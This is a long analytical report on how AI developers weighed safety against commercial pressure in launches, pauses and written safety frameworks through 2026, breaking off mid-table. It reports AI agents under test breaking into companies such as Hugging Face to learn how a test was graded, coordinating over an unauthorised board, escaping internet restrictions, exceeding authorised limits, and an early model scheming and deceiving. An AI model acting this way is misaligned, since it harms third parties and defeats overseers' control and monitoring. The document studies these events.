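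In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without waiting for approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI, which was supposed to review such tests beforehand. Daniel Kokotajlo made this public through the *New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then looked into it and confirmed his account. The test was small, and there is no sign that it hurt anyone. But the only innocent explanation for skipping the review seems to be carelessness, and even that would mean Microsoft gave the board's approval little weight.

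Google kept its conversational models mostly private before ChatGPT. It opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, and Bloomberg reported the following month that Google's own reviewers had judged it not ready because it could cause harm. In tests, its advice on landing a plane would have led to a crash. According to Bloomberg, the head of the review group overruled her team's assessment. She replied that she had added to the list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who decided on a limited, experimental launch. This is one of the few publicly known cases in which executives heard a specific warning and set it aside. They may have been right that an "experiment" label was enough for a chatbot whose main fault was getting things wrong.

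Employees told the *Washington Post* that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a launch date in May 2024, and had sent out invitations to the launch party before the tests were finished. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI agreed that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. It presented the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, which is probably why the date was hard to move.

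OpenAI published its full safety results for GPT-4o in August, rating the model "medium" for persuasion and "low" for the other dangers it tracked. Its rules allowed it to release a model with those ratings, so longer testing might have led to the same launch, but executives could not have known that when they set the date.

In 2025 two developers released models before publishing safety reports on them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published its report on the model's tests and safeguards, which it calls a model card, about three weeks later. The card gave little detail about dangerous capabilities. Google said that the first release had been experimental and that it had tested the model. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, one day after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on X, and did not publish a safety report until late August. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic,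 which compete with xAI, called the omission irresponsible, and anyone could confirm that the report was missing.

A company may have run the tests even when the report is missing. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. But these launches show that neither Google nor xAI would hold a model for a few weeks so that outsiders could read the results first.

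### Precautionary safeguards in 2025 and early 2026

By mid-2025 Anthropic and OpenAI could respond to a worrying test result by treating the model as dangerous and releasing it with extra protection, without changing the launch date.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any previous release, because it concluded after testing that it could not rule out a serious danger. In one trial, it asked people to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, though the groups were small. The safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller models that check requests and answers in real time and block help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic also tightened security to make the model's weights harder to steal.

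These measures had drawbacks. An earlier research version of the classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by about 24% and made it refuse slightly more harmless requests. There is no public evidence that the measures delayed Opus 4. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to adopt them, since a company that sells to banks and governments doesn't want its model weights stolen or its product linked to a biological attack.

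Another finding changed Opus 4 itself. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that an early version schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic traced much of the early version's bad behaviour to training data it had accidentally left out, and it released a later version. Fixing the model cost less than abandoning it, and an unreliable model would also have been harder to sell.

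In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. The company had no definite evidence that the system could help a beginner cause severe biological harm, but it treated the risk as "High" and added monitoring and account bans. It did the same for GPT-5, which it launched in August. In February 2026 it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for hacking.

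Cautious ratings like these are good policy when a test can't settle how dangerous a model is. They also cost companies fairly little revenue, because very few paying customers want help with a biological virus. Hacking is a harder case for a business, because many legitimate customers want to find flaws in software.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In late March 2026, a mistake in Anthropic's publishing system exposed a draft announcement of a new model called Claude Mythos. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought Mythos was far ahead of any other model at hacking and wanted to give it first to organisations that could use it to repair their own software. Anthropic also described the model as expensive to run and not ready for general release. The draft is valuable evidence because Anthropic wrote it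 before anyone had accused the company of having other motives, and it contains both a safety reason and a commercial one for limiting the release.

On 7 April Anthropic announced the model as Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. All of them had to use the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output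 tokens.

Anthropic's safety framework did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview, according to a footnote in the model's *System Card* (2026). The company also judged that catastrophic risks remained low, and it expected the risk from new kinds of biological weapon to stay low even with a general release. It limited sales because it feared a wave of cyberattacks, so the case provides little evidence of how it would respond to a danger of extinction.

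Before giving an early version of Mythos to its staff on 24 February, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. This delay over the model's own behaviour was much shorter than the months the public waited because outsiders might misuse it. Anthropic rated the risk of the model misbehaving as very low, though higher than for earlier models. It later reported problems in its own safety processes that it had noticed only after staff began using Mythos.

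### The sceptics' explanations

Cost is the best documented of the other motives. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that the leaked draft described Mythos as "very expensive for us to serve", and that Anthropic wanted to make it "much more efficient before any general release". When the company released a model of this class to everyone in June, it charged $10 and $50 for a million tokens, 60% less than the April price. The lower price may not reflect lower costs, but it suggests that Anthropic had made such models cheaper to run in the same weeks that it was working on safeguards. Either the efficiency work or the safeguards could have determined the release date.

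A related suspicion is that Anthropic did not have enough chips. At the end of April it wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120, and the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives security and compute as the reasons. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors. One source in Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* worried that extra users would leave less capacity for the government. Anthropic's spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint".

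That reply is only partly convincing. Amodei said that the company's revenue had grown much faster in early 2026 than it had planned for, so it probably did not have many spare chips for an expensive new model. But a company desperate for capacity would not have asked to serve 70 more organisations or given away $100 million of usage, which buys 800 billion tokens of output at the April price. It would more likely have charged a high price and let customers use the model for whatever they wanted.

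The third explanation is publicity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, points out that Anthropic had never before published a model card for a model it had not put on general sale. This one was 244 pages long. Saying that a product is too dangerous to sell attracts attention to it, and some of the partners were investors in Anthropic or suppliers of its chips. But the makers of OpenBSD and other software confirmed the problem by repairing the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi contrasts the case with GPT-2, where OpenAI had a vague fear about a model that turned out to be harmless. He thinks that if Mythos had been on general sale, anyone with a credit card could have used it to attack nearly all the software on Earth.

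Cost and scarce chips can explain why Anthropic did not offer Mythos to everybody in April, but not why it chose partners by the software they maintained or forbade them to use the model for anything else. Without the safety concern, Anthropic would probably have released Mythos slowly and at a high price to its largest customers. The concern therefore seems to have influenced who got the model and what they could do with it. How much it affected the length of the delay is much less certain.

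### How the restriction ended

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. By then its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and repairing them had become the slow part of the work. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet developed.

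One week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the new version for vetted partners, with safeguards added. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that Dianne Penn, who manages research products at Anthropic, attributed the timing to greater confidence in those safeguards. Nolan also notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week earlier. The planned share sale gave the company an obvious reason to put its best product on the market.

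The two statements can be partly reconciled. On 2 June Anthropic wanted safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to obstruct other users. Fable 5's safeguards were less ambitious. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Penn called this "deliberately more conservative" and expected it to catch some harmless requests. At least 95% of sessions in early use never triggered it. Anthropic had also said in April that it would try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before any wider release, so the general plan was older than the filing. However, Anthropic has not published an explanation of what changed in those seven days.

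Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* considers the cautious rollout justified but notes that somebody apparently got round the guardrails shortly after the release. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that Andy Jassy of Amazon told the White House about one way of doing this, and the government's June suspension followed. In April, Anthropic was investigating possible unauthorised access to Mythos, the restricted version.

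Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June, possibly without safeguards. Stratechery found that Fable 5 made GPT-5.5 feel "small and dumb", so rivals do not seem to have sold anything similar to the public during those nine weeks. Anthropic's clear lead made waiting safer for its business. It also meant that the delay could keep these abilities from attackers, who could not get them elsewhere.

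### Safeguards, access, delay and cancellation

The table lists the cases in order of date. The last column gives the competitive setting or the best explanation other than safety.

| Launch | Concern | Decision | Delay | Rivals and other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Feb 2019 | Fake news, spam | Released in stages | Almost 9 months | Few rivals; publicity |
| First Claude, 2022 | Speeding up AI progress | Kept for research | About a year | Ahead of public models; small company |
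| Bing test in India, late 2022 | Untested model | Went ahead without approval | None | Microsoft wanted to challenge Google; carelessness |
| Bing chatbot, Feb 2023 | Erratic behaviour | Went ahead, limits added later | None | Race with Google |
| GPT-4, Mar 2023 | Harmful answers, misuse | Tests and added safeguards | Up to 7 months | Clear lead; product also improved |
| Bard, Mar 2023 | Dangerous advice | Went ahead as an "experiment" | None known | Pressure from ChatGPT |
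| Voice Engine, Mar 2024 | Impersonation | Small group of partners | Over a year | Minor product; lawsuits |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Too little time to test | Went ahead | None | Google event the next day |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mar 2025 | No safety report | Went ahead | None (report about 3 weeks late) | Close race with OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Biological weapons | Stricter safeguards | None known | Close race; theft and liability |
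| Grok 4, July 2025 | No safety report | Went ahead | None (report about 6 weeks late) | Catching up with leaders |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biological weapons | Stricter safeguards | None known | Close race; liability |
| OpenAI open-weight model, Aug 2025 | Misuse of weights | More tests | About 3 weeks | Kimi K2 released |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Apr 2026 | Cyberattacks | Vetted partners only | 9 weeks until Fable 5 | Clear lead; cost, chips, publicity |

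Six of the fourteen launches went ahead with no publicly known change beforehand. In three of the others the company narrowed access, in three it mainly took more time, and in two it added safeguards and kept to its schedule. This count understates how common safeguards are, because Anthropic and OpenAI kept using them for later models, and they are now the normal response to a bad test result at those two companies. None of the fourteen is a clear case of a company permanently abandoning a major product because of its testers' findings.

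Companies seem to prefer the safety measures that lose them the least business. Blocking questions about viruses loses few customers, while a delay gives a rival time to take many. Most of the long delays came when a company had a lead, as with GPT-4 and Mythos, and most of the launches that went ahead were by companies that felt pressure from competitors. Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts roughly this pattern. OpenAI's open-weight model is an exception, since OpenAI delayed it even though Chinese developers led that part of the market, but the delay was only three weeks. I would not put a number on the effect of a lead, because there are so few cases and the models differ so much.

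The sample also leaves out an unknown number of cancelled launches. A developer that drops a model after a frightening test has little reason to announce it, and doing so would show rivals what it had been building. The public first heard of Mythos through a leak. If such cancellations are common, the table understates safety's influence. Some ignored warnings must be missing too, because companies have even less reason to mention those. The public learned of the test in India about a year and a half after it took place, and might never have done so if Kokotajlo had signed OpenAI's agreement not to criticise the company.

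## Pauses and delays since July 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers admitted that AI models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers, and they had to explain what they would change. Such attacks are harder to hide than ignored warnings, which a company can keep to itself for years. Before that summer, most of the public evidence about developers' priorities had concerned launches. From July onwards, they also announced pauses in training, often with dates.

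### The break-ins

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face. Axios described the attack as an autonomous effort to score higher on the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. In August, METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack after exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, and that they seemed to attack mainly to find out how the test was graded.

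KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar admissions over the next two months. On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three unnamed organisations. On 5 August Meta said that its model Muse had broken into another company during a test by Irregular, a security start-up, and blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access. Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

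LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* mentions two more incidents involving OpenAI. One in May involved RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and the other was a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

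Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that none of the break-ins had caused significant harm so far. But the models did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, which is how people who fear a loss of control expect it to start. The incidents at all four companies happened during the companies' own tests, so competition is a weaker excuse for inaction here than it is for launching a model.

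### What stopped in August

By the end of July, Altman had said the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause training. He called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

OpenAI said on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research systems and tested them for weaknesses by attacking them. It was still holding back its largest planned RL run, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). RL was the obvious stage to stop because a model may run programs and use tools during it, and could use them to attack someone.

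The company also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It later allowed this work to resume case by case, under tighter restrictions, and gave priority to moving safety research into the secured systems. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had also shifted resources towards safety.

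Some of these changes may eventually cost more than the pause, because they have no end date. OpenAI's expanded monitoring, which checks what its models do when they use tools, adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. OpenAI wants the system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a suspicious action. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

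OpenAI said all this had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", in a statement quoted by PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later reported that the company restarted the largest run on 28 August, ten days after that statement. The hold may have delayed OpenAI by weeks or by almost no time, depending on when it had first planned to begin.

Anthropic disclosed its own response on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted hacking tests run by outside evaluators and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Stopping the tests was a sensible way to prevent another break-in, but it also meant that Anthropic learned less about what its models could do. Neither measure kept a product from customers, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

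By then OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it had concluded that Astra might have "Critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety framework. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, the first time it had rated a model that high, and began releasing Astra to selected organisations two days later. Ordinary customers were to get a version later that refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. Anthropic had sold Fable 5 in much the same way. OpenAI thus responded to its highest rating by restricting some of Astra's abilities, and the first customers had the model within four weeks of the August finding.

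### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's agents bypassed the internet restrictions in a training run and put questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's explanation that its safety case for the run had wrongly assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the company's second pause in three months. KQED's headline links the pause to agents that had probed government websites, but OpenAI attributes it to the 20 September incident.

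The monitoring system raised an alert, but the agent's run didn't halt automatically as it should have, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced its 30-minute limit for such decisions. The lapse did no known harm, but it shows that a company can sincerely adopt a rule and still fail to follow it the first time it matters.

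Before resuming training, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and further attack its own systems to look for others. It told teams of agents to try to escape, and they found several unknown flaws, including one in compression software that many other companies use. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

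OpenAI resumed RL and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, by its own count 11 days after the pause began. But it decided on the wider pause some time after stopping the first run, and published that decision by 25 September, so most of its frontier training was off for between 6 and 11 days. The public learned of the restart only on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

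OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, even though its scoring procedure had correctly penalised the behaviour. Closing the gap would have been enough to keep the model off the internet, so the decision to abandon the model suggests that OpenAI was also worried about the model itself. How much the company gave up depends on the size of the training run and how much of it was complete.

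### Two releases that slipped

On 28 September OpenAI halted the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra around 17 November. If that model replaced the shelved one, customers waited roughly two to seven weeks longer than planned.

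An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, because a customer who gives it access to one company account needs it to stay out of the others. OpenAI might have held GPT-6.1 Astra back for commercial reasons, without any thought of catastrophe. The decision is still evidence of how OpenAI treats its researchers' objections, because the company already had a launch month in mind and three competitors were selling strong models.

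Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He said this while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and the example suited his argument because it presented Meta as able to manage the problem by itself. Knowing the original launch date would make his claim much easier to assess.

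### Anthropic postpones its next model

On 30 November Anthropic announced two separate delays, one to the release of advanced AI models and one to the training of its latest model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei presented them among several steps that Anthropic had taken without waiting for its rivals. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentioned only the first delay in its headline, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* mentioned only the second.

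The first delay moved the start of pre-training for Anthropic's next frontier model from November to January, at least six weeks later. The second postponed the general release of some frontier models until Anthropic could better detect and prevent misuse. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research and development continued. Amodei acknowledged "costly delays" in launching models internally and commercially, but press accounts of his essay don't name the models he was holding back.

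Holding back a finished model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, mainly protects the public from people who would misuse it. If a developer postpones pre-training, the more capable model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can steal it, and it can't escape from a test or speed up the company's research. The November delay was the first time since July that a leading developer had publicly postponed a model's pre-training for safety reasons.

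Amodei said the extra time was mainly for protecting the model's weights from theft and improving its alignment. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes the work in most detail. Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It is also checking its pre-training data and RL tasks for anything that might teach a model bad habits. Before using a major new algorithm in training, it assesses whether people will still be able to monitor the resulting model. An example of a profitable algorithm that Anthropic had rejected on those grounds would be very strong evidence that it weighs safety in its decisions.

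Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and the teams that run its finished models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. These moves are stronger evidence that Anthropic weighs safety than a changed date would be, because experienced researchers are scarce and their absence will still affect their old teams after January.

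Amodei also introduced a 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company will not use the model for research into making future models more capable, but it can use it for security, alignment and safety work as soon as it clears the model for internal use. The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before using it to build its successor. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days across the industry, at least four times as long as Anthropic's own wait. He called the 14-day wait an experiment that the company might extend.

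The wait probably slows Anthropic only slightly, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. Hypothetically, if a new model made their work 10% faster, a 14-day wait would lose them about a day and a half of progress. If it made their work 50% faster, they would lose a week. The loss stays small until each new model speeds up research enormously, which is also when the wait would matter most for safety.

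Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile account of the announcement, objects that outsiders can't verify any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough to begin. Anthropic also decides what counts as capabilities research and what counts as safety research, though a tool for finding bugs in training code could serve either.

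But the same article contains the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic disclosed in its stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new frontier model "for more than a month". As the article acknowledges, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The filing date also shows that Anthropic made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei's essay, and before employees told Axios about their fears in November. According to Tech Trenches, the prospectus gave the theft of weights as the reason, so either alignment became a second reason later or Anthropic's lawyers left it out.

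### What the companies kept releasing

The table sets the pauses beside the better-known launches of the same months.

| Month | Slowed or stopped | Released |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's RL on models for release (two weeks) and its largest RL run (until 28 August); Anthropic's outside hacking tests and some RL | Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer |
| September | Training and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models (from 20 September); GPT-6.1 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 |
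| October | Anthropic's next pre-training run, as disclosed in its prospectus | First of Google's Gemini 4 models |
| November | The same run; general release of some Anthropic models | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Gemini 4 Neon |

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first asked the industry to slow down. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. These releases don't necessarily contradict a slowdown, because a model on sale in November went through pre-training much earlier, and a pause in training affects customers only months later. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore still had new products to sell while they were slowing down, though OpenAI lost one launch.

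Google does not appear to have announced any pause after its disclosure in September. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and claimed that the last of them, Neon, ranked first on one index of coding ability. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement. Companies aren't obliged to announce a paused run, so Google may have made changes privately, but there is less public evidence that it acted on its own incident than that OpenAI or Anthropic acted on theirs.

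### What six weeks cost

Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year. If a delay pushed back everything that a company was doing, it would cost

points lost = points per year × weeks of delay ÷ 52

For Anthropic's six-week delay, this gives 1.6 to 1.7 points, roughly a tenth of the 17 or so points that OpenAI's best model gained in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Even a
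 difference this small can matter because the leading models are very close together. The median model to reach first place on the index has stayed there for about seven weeks, so a developer that arrives six weeks late could miss most of a typical stay in first place.

The same formula gives a little over half a point for OpenAI's two-week pause in August and a little under half a point for its 11-day pause in September, or about one point in total. These figures are upper limits, because OpenAI stopped only some of its work and could use the time for the rest.

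Anthropic's loss is probably below 1.7 points as well. Its researchers carried on with smaller experiments, so in January they can start from a better recipe than they had in November. They can also keep improving existing models with RL. Meanwhile, Anthropic can use the chips reserved for the run to serve customers and earn money. The loss would reach 1.7 points only if none of this helped.

After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the pace on Epoch's index also doubled, six weeks of progress would add about 3.4 points, twice as much as at the earlier pace. But a company working at double speed would still make 92 weeks' worth of last year's progress in a year, even after losing six weeks (46 × 2). By this estimate, Anthropic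 slowed down compared with what it could have done, but still progressed much faster than in 2025.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", given that the top American developers are usually only a few months apart and their lead over Chinese rivals is rarely more than six to 12 months. Defending the restrictions on Mythos in October, he had written that they had probably erased a "significant chunk" of Anthropic's lead of several months. Those restrictions lasted longer than six weeks, but Anthropic could use Mythos for its own research throughout, whereas it has to wait for the next model like everyone else.

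### Lawsuits, regulators and shareholders

Fear of lawsuits can explain much of what OpenAI did in August and September, since a developer whose agents break into another company can expect a claim for damages. That fear would account for tightening its networks and stopping activities that might hurt outsiders, but it doesn't explain as well why OpenAI abandoned a training run when it could have kept the resulting model behind the repaired controls.

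There is some evidence against this explanation in Anthropic's case. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which Amodei says he wants any AI law to leave existing liability intact, so that a company that followed the law could still be sued for carelessness. A company that slowed down mainly because it feared lawsuits would have good reason to ask for protection from them. This is only a statement, but it goes against Anthropic's financial interest.

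US regulators may have had more influence than European ones. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but LawAI argues that the duty depends on an uncertain definition. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident, and has not said whether it reported the Australian breach to the EU's AI Office. It would be strange for a company acting out of fear of European regulators to pause training, which no known rule required, but not file a report that a broad reading of the law would have required. The US government, meanwhile, had forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June at very short notice. This gives every developer a reason to pause voluntarily after an incident, before officials impose a broader stop.

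The stock market explanation applies mainly to Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it listed on 19 November. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but some funds had to buy the stock that day because a major index was adding it at the close of trading. Nobody can separate the effect of the announcement from the effect of the index, so the rise doesn't establish that caution is good for the share price. The safest conclusion is that investors did not treat the delay as a disaster.

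The order of events also suggests that Anthropic didn't delay the run for publicity, though publicity is a better explanation for Amodei's essay. If Anthropic had wanted the delay to impress investors, it would have wanted them to notice it before they bought the shares. Instead it mentioned the delay among the risks in its prospectus, warning that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce its revenue. Amodei wrote his essay after Anthropic had received the investors' money.

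### Repairs and concern

The need for repairs is the hardest explanation to separate from concern about safety, because the companies were responding to real faults. A factory stops its production line when a machine injures a visitor, whatever its owner believes about the future of humanity. OpenAI paused in September when a basic assumption about its network proved false, and resumed once it had repaired the gap and searched for others. A developer that cared only about its reputation would have done something similar.

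Anthropic's delay was also partly a repair. Stolen weights could let criminals use a model without its safeguards, but they would also give a rival an extremely expensive product. The restricted clusters also protect training methods, which any company would want to keep secret. Companies have a weaker commercial motive to improve alignment. Customers want obedient models, but they rarely pay extra for a company to check whether people will be able to monitor a future one.

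The other explanations therefore account for most of the security work and for the pauses that followed an attack on someone else. Concern about the models themselves better explains why OpenAI decided to abandon the escaped model, and why Anthropic transferred senior staff and waited 14 days. These steps are smaller than the headline pauses, though the staff transfer may prove expensive.

### A pause after an incident and a pause before one

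Amodei stressed that Anthropic's delay was not prompted by an incident or a credible fear of one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, contrasted this with OpenAI's September pause. If Amodei's description is accurate, the delay is better evidence of concern about safety than OpenAI's pause, because a company with no break-in to explain can continue training without anybody noticing.

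Postponing a training run without an incident can be stronger evidence that a developer worries about catastrophe than pausing after one, as an example with invented percentages shows. Suppose that a developer worried about catastrophe would pause in 95% of cases after its agents had attacked another company, and that one worried only about lawsuits and reputation would pause in 80%. After seeing a pause, an observer who started at even odds should be only about 54% confident that the developer was worried about catastrophe. Now suppose that, without an incident, the first developer would postpone its next big training run in 30% of cases and the second in 5%. A postponement would raise the observer's confidence from even odds to about 86%. If ordinary problems, such as an unfinished data centre, would make the second developer postpone in 15% of cases, the observer's confidence would rise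 to only 67%. This last assumption matters because nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its clusters and data were ready in November.

The decision to delay pre-training was "proactive" in the sense that nothing new had gone wrong, but it followed several incidents that summer. Anthropic reported in July that its own models had carried out three break-ins, and it paused some of its RL in August. In September Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. The decision to delay was public by 26 October, within about three months of Anthropic's disclosure. Without the summer's incidents, Anthropic might well have begun the run on time.

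This suggests that the incidents contributed to the delay, but it doesn't make the delay insincere. Executives had heard the theoretical argument for years, and the long pauses in training began only after models had attacked real companies. Even Altman, who had written about the danger of superhuman machines since 2015, described the break-in as the first incident he had felt. If leaders respond mainly to events they have experienced, they will handle a risk much better when it causes small incidents first.

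Outside evaluators could settle some of the remaining doubt. METR has already seen internal data at Anthropic, and someone with an employee's access could check the original training schedule and whether the company observes its 14-day wait. But thezvi reports that the developers have not given evaluators quite the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety work falls short by January. An extension would hurt Anthropic more than the first six weeks did, because Google and OpenAI have kept releasing models.

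## Written safety commitments and whether companies kept them

Amodei described Anthropic's recent precautions as voluntary steps that the company hoped to formalise over time. Anthropic and its main rivals already had formal rules for such precautions, known as safety frameworks. In these, a developer states in advance which dangerous abilities would make it add protection to a model or hold it back. Outsiders can then compare the developer's actions with what it promised before any money was at stake.

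### From a dangerous ability to a decision

A framework starts with capability thresholds, which describe the model abilities that would make ordinary precautions inadequate. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use biological or chemical weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

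Suppose Halden, the invented developer whose model helped beginners with a dangerous virus, had such a policy. Its staff would first run automated tests that roughly track the dangerous ability. If the model scored well, they would then run slower, more realistic trials, perhaps in a laboratory. They would test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined criminal might find a way around the refusals. If the results were unclear, a cautious developer would assume the model had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

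Halden would then need the safeguards its policy requires for that threshold, usually protections against misuse by customers and theft of the weights. Finally, someone has to decide whether those safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide. At Google DeepMind, internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council decide. At OpenAI, a group of staff advises the company's leaders, who make the decision. At all three companies, the people who judge the safeguards normally work for the company that wants to launch the model.

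### When the safeguard is not ready

These policies matter most when a model has crossed a threshold, the launch is close and the protection doesn't work yet. The table compares what five developers have written about that situation. OpenAI's rules come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Developer | Date of text | If the safeguard is not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Must delay only models that could transform AI research, and only in certain competitive situations |
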